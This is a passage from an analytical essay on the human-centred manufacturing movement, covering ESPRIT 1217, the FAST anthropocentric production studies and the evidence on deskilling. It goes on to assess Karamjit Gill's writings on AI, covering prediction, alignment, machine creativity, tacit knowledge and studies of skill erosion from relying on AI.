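- On the University of Bremen campus, the partners showed scheduling software for a workshop cell, along with the Danish sketching module.

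The sketching module let people draw a part by hand, discuss it, and send the finished sketch to a CAD system. Suppose a machinist finds that a shoulder on a shaft leaves no room for the tool. In a conventional plant, he reports the fault and waits for a new drawing. With a shared sketch, he can draw a narrower shoulder, the designer can object that it will crack, and they can settle on a groove before anyone changes the formal drawing. In *Human-centred CIM*, Badham regarded the approach as a radical alternative to Taylorist CIM and wanted more work on this boundary between design and manufacturing.

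The demonstrations showed that the equipment could work, but CORDIS overstates the result when it reports that they "proved" the flexibility and robustness of the human-centred approach. Its entry gives no figures for output, scrap or delivery times, and no comparison with a similar cell under conventional management. The entry also says that a company installing such a system for the first time needs significant changes in organisation, culture, training and finance, which could easily cost more than the computers. The published results provide very little evidence on whether the work achieved its aim, which Murphy (1989), in *The ESPRIT Project*, describes as human skill "in harmony with leading-edge computerised manufacturing technology".

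Six of the partners, including Rolls-Royce, BICC and Krupp Atlas Elektronik, expected to sell products and services based on the project during 1990. Some probably reached the market. Wobbe (1996), in *Anthropocentric Production Systems are Socio-Technological Innovations*, writes that WOP, a German package for shop-floor programming, was on sale, and that "the same holds true" for a design sketchpad and a scheduling system for groups. The last two sound very like the sketching module and the Bremen scheduler. But Wobbe names no manufacturer or customer for them, and he worked for the Commission, which had funded the project.

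Andrew Ainger worked at Human Centred Systems Ltd, a firm in Berkshire, and had co-written a conference paper on human skill and computer power for ESPRIT in 1987. Ainger, Kaura and Ennals (1995) later recommended the approach to managers in *Executive guide to business success through human-centred systems*, which has an appendix on project 1217. People were therefore still promoting the ideas five years on, but this doesn't show how many factories bought the software.

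The big machine tool manufacturers had changed little. Corbett (1996), in *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology*, surveyed producers of CNC tools in Britain, Germany and Japan and found that they shared essentially technocentric views, despite serving different customers. Corbett had worked on both the lathe and the ESPRIT project, so he had reason to hope for a different result.

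### From workers' dignity to European competitiveness

The movement's ideas next entered the Commission's own research through FAST (Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology), its programme for studying the long-term effects of technology. Gill's texts disagree about the date of this work, and in 1996 he placed it in the 1980s. The official entry, CORDIS's *Community programme (EEC) in the field of strategic analysis, forecasting and evaluation*, dates the relevant phase of FAST to 1989-1993. Within it, the research on "anthropocentric production systems" (APS) ran from 1989 to 1992, according to Wobbe (1992), in *What are anthropocentric production systems?*

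FAST funded studies rather than factories, sharing the cost with the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Research teams from every Community country took part, along with researchers from the United States, Japan and Australia. They worked in four networks, covering national conditions, technical priorities, case studies and comparisons of industrial culture. Together they produced more than twenty reports.

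Werner Wobbe, the Commission official who wrote the lead report, gave APS six principles:

- decentralised production units
- full use of human abilities
- continual learning, in a company organised to support it
- less division of labour
- collaborative organisation
- technology adapted to all this

If a customer changes an order in a Taylorist plant, the change passes from the sales office to design, planning, programming and the foreman, and can wait in a queue at each. In an APS plant, the designer goes to the production island and settles the change with the people who will make the part, and they rearrange their own week around it. Wobbe stressed that a company could partly achieve this without special technology.

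His case for it was economic. Low-wage countries could make standard goods more cheaply, so European firms had to compete on customised, high-quality products. He described a large British electro-mechanical manufacturer that kept trying to reduce the number of variants it made, but the number rose steadily while batches shrank and repeat orders fell. A separate planning department is efficient if it can plan a job once and the factory repeats it ten thousand times. If the factory makes only twelve, planning is a large part of the cost, which justifies paying for workers who can do it themselves.

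For the ESPRIT project, Cooley wanted a system in which "the worker will dominate the machine", and he listed the dignity of the individual among its concerns. By 1992, however, Wobbe was insisting that APS were a competitive tool and "not a derivative of social policies or the humanisation of working life". This change came from within the movement. Cooley co-wrote a 1990 FAST report called *European Competitiveness in the 21st Century*, and he had already presented the ESPRIT system as suited to Europe's skilled workers and smaller companies.

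The new competitiveness argument gave employers a reason to listen, which the Lucas stewards had never managed to do, and it could be tested. Wobbe could point to studies finding that flexible manufacturing systems were hardly economic under Taylorist organisation. But the argument also made the case for workers' control depend on whether such control helped firms compete. If a firm makes millions of identical plugs and Taylorism is cheaper, competitiveness is no reason to give its workers control, although the argument from dignity applies to them most of all. Wobbe's principles also leave out what a factory should make, a question the Lucas stewards had raised. Once APS was justified as a way to compete, it had to outperform the alternatives, notably the "lean production" that managers were copying from Japan. Wobbe noted that many people took lean production to mean firing workers.

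CORDIS lists the APS study, coordinated from Gelsenkirchen, with an objective that already calls these systems "the key to the modernization of the European manufacturing base". This favourable starting point makes the discouraging findings of Franz Lehner, who compared the country studies, more believable. According to Wobbe's summary, Lehner found that adoption was slow and uneven, and that companies were mostly installing new computer systems along traditional lines, with a high division of labour. APS was growing, especially in the more competitive and technologically sophisticated industries, but the overwhelming majority of firms had not changed.

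Britain had two of the obstacles Lehner identified. Weak vocational training left it short of skilled labour, as in Spain and Portugal, so managers who wanted to hand over planning might have no workers able to do it. Low trust between managers and workers, as in France and Italy, made it hard to redesign jobs. Managers may fear that workers will use their discretion to slow down, and workers may expect to be given extra duties without extra pay.

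Wobbe blamed the slow spread mainly on lack of awareness, knowledge and experience. That may be true, but advocates could give the same explanation for any idea that spreads slowly. The pattern across industries also does not show that APS made firms competitive, since successful firms could better afford to train people and experiment.

### Did flexible manufacturing deskill machinists?

All these projects assumed that conventional automation was taking skill away from workers. Scott found a more mixed picture in a field study of fifteen British flexible manufacturing systems, which included interviews with machinists, engineers and managers. The systems needed craft skills, both to get started and to keep running, rather than making them obsolete. Plants tended to cope better with demands for productivity and adaptability where operators had more discretion. Even so, managers usually preferred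 to keep operators out of programming and the choice of working methods, while letting them swap between servicing and ancillary jobs.

In *New technology and job design*, Burnes (1988) followed the introduction of CNC machines at nine engineering companies over three years. He rejected the view that technology determines jobs and put more weight on managers' values and competence and on each company's structures and practices.

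Later work reached similar conclusions. Butcher (2003), in *An Evaluation of hypermedia information systems support for CNC machinists*, reviews studies from several countries. One, by Zicklin, found that numerical control changed the level and mix of skills in a factory, but its findings did not support the deskilling thesis. In Dutch case studies, machinists were overqualified for what managers let them do. Experiments by Jackson and Wall found that machines spent less time idle as operators learned to prevent faults. German firms were readier than British ones to let machinists program. One review that Butcher cites lists unionisation among the influences towards deskilled jobs, which is awkward for a movement with trade union roots. Butcher concludes that nobody has conclusively disproved deskilling, but that it is only one possible outcome.

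This counts against any claim that automation inevitably deskills workers. Defenders of Braverman can reply that he was concerned with discretion as well as ability, and that a machinist who knows how to fix a program but is not allowed to has lost something real. Scott's results support them on that point.

This is less of a problem for Cooley and Rosenbrock, because they had always said that engineers and employers had a choice. But if managers' values matter most, redesigning the lathe may be the wrong place to start. An employer can buy a machine that any operator could program, then give the password only to the programming office. Wobbe accepted that technology alone guarantees nothing. The best remaining argument for human-centred equipment is that a manager who wants machinists to program cannot let them do so on a lathe that takes only tapes from the office.

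### Gill's synthesis and the argument over the word

In the European projects, Gill mainly connected people and interpreted the work. He was not among the coordinators of the four FAST networks, and CORDIS does not list his Brighton centre among the organisations planning to sell the results of ESPRIT 1217. By his own account, he was involved in a symposium with Japanese researchers in 1989 and then in a European-Japanese collaboration under FAST.

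In 1990 Gill wrote a summary of European human-centred research, which the Japanese company NTT Data published. In 1993 he contributed a chapter on education and social innovation to a set of FAST volumes on industry in a global context. The set, which Wobbe edited with help from M. Nakashima, included work on Japanese companies. Wobbe thought Japanese firms were only beginning to discuss group work and decentralised responsibility, and that Western observers were wrong to believe they already had them, so Europeans were not simply copying a Japanese model.

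In a book chapter and a journal article published in 1996, Gill brought together human-machine symbiosis and the Lucas idea of socially useful technology from Britain, participatory democracy from Scandinavia, and the humanisation of work from Germany. He presented the APS programme as the place where these ideas converged.

That account explains well where the ideas came from, but it overstates how far they converged. The preface to Wobbe's 1992 report says that national traditions had produced different interpretations of APS, and that the teams agreed on a "common minimal definition". The report also expressly denies that APS derived from the humanisation of work, the German strand in Gill's synthesis.

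The word "human-centred" was also vague, as C. Boyne had complained two years earlier in *Notes towards a definition of human-centred computing*. Gill's own definition, which Moore (1996) quotes with approval in *Human-centred design*, describes a tradition that "places human need, skill, creativity and potentiality at the centre", but does not say what to do when these conflict. Leavesden is a hard case because the plant made helicopter engines, many of them for armed forces. A turning cell there might give machinists all the control Cooley wanted and still fail the Lucas stewards' test of social usefulness.

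Rauner and colleagues' partial reply was that the people affected should settle the meaning as the design went along. A defender could also borrow from Wittgenstein, whom Boyne cites, and say that a word such as "game" can be useful even though its cases share no single feature. Both replies work better for a design team than for a funder, who needs to know what would count as failure.

Boyne's own test, whether people choose their goals as well as their methods, is clearer, but these projects all fell far short of it. The machinist at Leavesden, for example, might choose how to cut the shaft but had no say in where the helicopter was sent.

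## Gill's views on AI, 1997 to 2026

After the European factory programmes ended, Gill turned from manufacturing to culture. He coordinated the EU-India Cross-Cultural Innovation Network, a group of European and Indian universities, and Cooley chaired its steering committee. Gill recalls in *Transformative engagement* (2016) that *AI & Society* also changed, from a journal of human-centred systems in the 1990s to one of "knowledge, culture, and communication". By 2016, its editorials were about superintelligence and big data.

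Those editorials are the main record of what Gill thinks about AI. Much of each one summarises newspaper columns, other people's books and the articles in the issue, and Gill often phrases his own opinions as questions, so he asserts less than a quick reading suggests.

### From judgement to data

Gill's central idea comes from Weizenbaum, whose 1976 book was subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. Gill reused the phrase as the title of a 2019 editorial in memory of Weizenbaum and Dreyfus. In his 2016 editorial on Cooley, Gill credits him with a similar warning, that turning people's knowledge and experience into data turns judgement into calculation and the person into an appendage of the machine.

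By 2020 Gill thought the problem had spread. In *Prediction paradigm* (Gill, 2020), he wrote that the 1980s had faced "judgment to calculation" and the 2020s faced "Human to Calculation". In *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!* (Gill, 2024), he described the new worry as turning "the human (outer-inner) into data", where the outer part is behaviour and the inner part is emotion.

One of his examples shows how this extends the critique of deskilling. Humu, an American company, analysed its clients' staff turnover and job satisfaction, and its "nudge engine" emailed employees to suggest small changes in behaviour. Suppose it had dealt with a manager who lets the same two people talk at every meeting:

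1. The software collects survey answers and staff records, much as Taylor's observers timed a machinist's movements.
2. It finds that teams where few people feel heard tend to lose staff, and predicts that hers will.
3. Before Thursday's meeting it emails her to suggest that she ask a quiet colleague to speak first.
4. It checks the next survey and adjusts its advice.

Just as Taylor's planning office took over decisions about cutting metal, the nudge engine takes over a decision about how to treat a colleague, which the manager would otherwise have made by looking at the faces around the table. Gill's source quotes the economist Iris Bohnet as saying that the behaviour matters and the outcome is the same whatever reasons people give themselves. Cooley would have disagreed, because a manager who notices a quiet colleague on her own can do it again without the email. But the colleague might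 reasonably prefer the email to waiting for the manager to notice.

For the wider context, Gill relies on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), in which she argues that technology companies turn human experience into data for profit and then try to "automate us". He objects to her remark that people were caught off guard, since Weizenbaum, Dreyfus and Cooley had been issuing warnings since the 1970s. His objection is only partly fair. Weizenbaum warned that speech recognition would make it easier to listen in on telephone calls, but none of the three described a business that makes money by predicting what millions of people will click on.

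Gill's extension of the argument from the workshop to social life is also looser than he makes it sound. An employer who captures a machinist's knowledge can stop paying for it, but a shop that correctly predicts what a customer will buy has not made her worse at choosing. Predictive policing, another of Gill's examples, causes a different kind of harm. Police patrol a district more because the records show more crime there, they make more arrests, and the new records confirm the prediction. This is a serious injustice, but nobody has lost a skill, and giving the people of the district more interesting work would not correct it.

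Gill's account of how the problem began is even weaker. He compares prediction to a virus that ethical limits may have constrained at MIT and Stanford before it escaped into Silicon Valley, where nothing constrained it. Yet in the same editorial he describes an MIT image collection that labelled people in racist and misogynistic terms, for which the university had just apologised.

### Existential risk, alignment and the "ethical machine"

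Gill takes existential risk seriously but says little about how to reduce it. In *Artificial super intelligence* (2016), he mostly reports the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his critics. The journal issue that article introduced included an important paper on the subject, *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution it would have to give up to win.

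Gill's own contribution was to ask which tasks people should never hand over to machines, such as deciding to switch off life support. He thought the outcome would depend on whether "we design machines with purpose or machines for calculation". This distinction comes from Rosenbrock, who argued in *Machines with a Purpose* (1990) that engineers trained to think only in terms of causes tend to leave human purposes out of their designs. But researchers who worry about loss of control mainly fear a machine that pursues the wrong goal very capably. Designers' good intentions do not rule that out, because the machine may learn something other than what they intended.

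After ChatGPT appeared, Gill wrote of a "cultural crisis" in *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment* (2023). He asked whether missing regulation, inadequate ethics or the culture of the technology industry had caused it, and he quoted the columnist John Naughton on engineers mesmerised by a technology they believe might threaten humanity. He compared generative AI to Faust's bargain, in which people get services that delight them and the devil gets their souls. On this view, much of the loss comes well before any superintelligence, as people get used to being treated as calculable. Gill gives no reason why someone who accepts this should not also worry about superintelligence.

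Gill's view of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, draws on the Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. Gill wrote in 2020 that human morals have evolved over centuries as learned behaviour and cannot simply be translated into logical rules. That is probably true, but AI companies do not usually rely on written rules alone. They also train a model on judgements of its answers, so that it picks up patterns of approval that nobody has spelled out. Pereira himself thought machines might one day learn moral norms by living alongside people.

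A better objection appeared in Gill's journal about a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), the cultural theorist Jan Söffner describes how an artist, Mo Salemy, put the same questions about gender to GPT in English and in Farsi. The English answer treated being transgender as something to respect, while the Farsi answer followed the Iranian government and called it an abomination. Söffner wanted the Farsi answer corrected, but he pointed out that each such correction spreads the values of whoever trains the model. The Lucas stewards had asked much the same question about who gets to make decisions about products.

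In the same exchange, Dietrich Brandt, a physicist whom Cooley had brought into the journal's circle, proposed an international AI safety foundation. He modelled it on the institutions that made flying safer after a series of disasters, partly by training and supervising everyone involved. Gill's editorials contain few proposals as practical.

Gill is more persuasive about the "ethical machine", a system that supposedly has moral standards built in. His 2024 editorial warns against giving such machines an "artificial sainthood", and mentions digital clones meant to pass on their makers' wisdom to virtual disciples. He had already said in 2020 that responsibility might shift from people to "machine ethics". For example, a hospital might buy a triage program with an ethics certificate, and the program might wrongly send a patient home. No one would take responsibility, because the doctor followed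 the program, the hospital bought a certified product, and the manufacturer met the standard.

As an alternative, Gill suggests a human-machine symbiosis drawing on two older traditions:

- **Martin Buber**, the Jewish philosopher, distinguished in *I and Thou* (1923) between treating something as an object to use (I-It) and meeting another being as a whole (I-Thou).
- **Shiva's dance**, in Hindu thought, creates and destroys the world in a continuing rhythm. Gill calls it a dance of harmony.

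He only asks whether these could help, and the first, I-Thou, is hard to reconcile with the warning from Weizenbaum that ends the editorial. Weizenbaum held that humans and computers belong to "separate and incommensurable realms", a warning Gill had discussed earlier that year in an editorial on ELIZA. If Weizenbaum is right, people's dealings with a computer seem to be entirely I-It, and it isn't clear what I-Thou adds. Perhaps Gill means that machines should leave room for people to meet one another, which would be a sensible aim that designers could act on.

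### Does computation only mimic creativity?

Gill takes his main claim about the limits of AI from Mihai Nadin, who studies anticipation in living things. Nadin argues that computation is closed to meaning. He says it can mimic the creative aspects of life "without being creative itself", and that deep learning is only extremely effective data processing. He adds that the most important part of chess was inventing it, which a program that wins at the game has not done.

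Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts know the earlier work. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns, when the cost of a line between each pair is known. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published a solution in 1926, after a question about building an electricity network in Moravia. Later researchers looked for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible lines. In the 1990s they found one that relied on random choices, and by 2000 they had a method without randomness that came extremely close to that goal.

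The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a paper on 23 November 2026 that closed the gap with a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), and said they had verified, simplified and clarified these ideas.

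If "mimic" means recombining what people have already done, the claim now looks false, at least for mathematics. Specialists had looked for this algorithm for decades, so the model had no answer to copy. It built on earlier techniques, but so does every mathematician. The claim may still be true if "mimic" means producing creative work without any experience of creating it. But then no algorithm, however original, could be evidence against the claim, and it no longer predicts anything about what computers will produce.

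Nadin's point about chess holds up better. Borůvka's problem existed because people wanted electricity and had to pay for the wire. The model did not need the network, and somebody had to think the problem worth solving. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, made a related argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of 11 September 2026 against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

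This is the best reply available to Gill, and it fits Rosenbrock's concern with purpose. Making it means giving up Nadin's claim about what machines can produce. It is about what people should keep for themselves, not what machines will never do. A model can propose problems as well as solve them, and mathematicians could stop trying to understand the answers. Whether purpose stays human will depend on what people decide, as Cooley always said about technology.

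### Tacit knowledge without rules

The movement's argument about tacit knowledge has a similar problem. In the 1980s it ran roughly like this: experts know more than they can state, a program contains only what someone has stated, so a program cannot contain what experts know. The second step was true of expert systems. It is not true of a learned model, such as the programs that now help doctors find polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer:

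1. Specialists mark the polyps in a large collection of images. They do not have to say how they recognised them.
2. The program, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, guesses where the polyps are in each image.
3. A training procedure compares the guess with the specialists' marks and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.
4. After many rounds, the network can find polyps in images it has never seen.

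Nobody has written a rule for what a polyp looks like or can extract one from the model's weights. Polanyi was right that people recognise faces without being able to say how, but it no longer follows that a machine can't learn to do the same.

The journal's writers have been slow to recognise this. *A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025) opens with ChatGPT but then repeats Ennals's criticism of knowledge engineers who believed in a single perfect scientific language, and his view that tacit knowledge presents "major problems" for computers. His criticism of the engineers was fair, but language models learned from ordinary writing and never needed a perfect language.

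Söffner did see the change. He observed that if language worked by innate rules, as the linguist Noam Chomsky taught, the older rule-based AI should have produced the best translators and chatbots, but it had not. He instead found the human difference in a feel for how to go on. A person who starts a sentence doesn't know how it will end, but senses how to continue, and stutters when something feels wrong. Söffner thinks this feel explains why people can speak sensibly after hearing far less language than a model has to process. The difference in data is large, but it could have other causes, such as brains that evolution has already prepared for language.

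Polanyi's own theory offers a more careful defence. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains it with a portrait of the American campaigner Ida B. Wells that an artist assembled from photographs of women and suffrage pamphlets. A viewer attends from the small pictures to the face, which disappears when she looks at them one by one. For Polanyi, tacit knowledge has this "from-to" structure and is intentional, meaning that somebody attends to something. A neural network also combines many details that mean little separately, but a test of how many polyps it finds cannot show whether anything in it attends to the result.

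The concept of tacit knowledge therefore describes human skill well, but it is a poor guide to what machines can do. It may even work against the workers it was meant to protect. A knowledge engineer could not easily write down a skill that a machinist could not explain, but a model can learn from recordings of the machinist at work. Gill's phrase about turning people into data has a more exact meaning here than he gives it.

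*AI and the expert*, an article Gill summarises in his 2024 editorial, complicates the demand that AI systems be explainable. It points out that highly trained experts often make judgements they cannot explain, and proposes asking when and how far it is ethical to accept the same from AI. The human-centred movement had spent decades defending people's right to exercise such judgement, so it can hardly object to AI just for being opaque, but it can ask who is responsible for the mistakes.

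### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Cooley based his warning that designers would lose their skills by working on computers on anecdotes. There is now better evidence that people can lose skills when they rely on computers, some of it from doctors who use programs that detect polyps.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI support at the end of 2021. Afterwards the doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than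 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points is large, but the plausible range is wide, from about 1.6 points to 10.5. The researchers also did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI beforehand, so something else may have changed over the winter. The results with AI support suggest that something did, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is also below the rate before they had AI. Either the AI helped very little or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study justifies a proper trial, but it does not yet prove that three months of AI support makes doctors worse.

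Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a stronger design in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. People who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners.

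This measures skill that people never acquired rather than skill they lost, and it covers a single short session. It is still close to what divided the UMIST team over the blank table. How much the missing skill matters depends on the job. Few people still need to do long division by hand, but a doctor who has to catch the program's misses must be able to spot a polyp without it.

AI can also leave people more time for the work that needs a person. Larry Stapleton, who joined the journal's board in Cooley's time, told White and colleagues about a bank where automation in the bereavement service gave staff more time to care for grieving families. This is a single anecdote without figures, but it fits the symbiosis Cooley hoped for.

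Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, has taken the Lucas stewards' ideas furthest in the debate about AI. In *Resisting AI* (2022), he treats the Lucas Plan as a precedent for socially useful technology and calls for workers' councils and people's councils that could decide how to use AI or refuse it altogether. Cooley generally wanted to redesign machines, whereas McQuillan doubts that much of current AI is worth redesigning. That doubt is harder to defend for programs that find early cancers.

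In the Polish clinics, Gill's councils could have doctors examine the bowel unaided before switching the AI on, or set aside some sessions without it to keep the doctors in practice. A patient in one of those sessions might prefer to have the AI on, while future patients need a doctor who can manage when it fails. The councils would still have to decide which patients should come first, because the term "human-centred" does not settle that.
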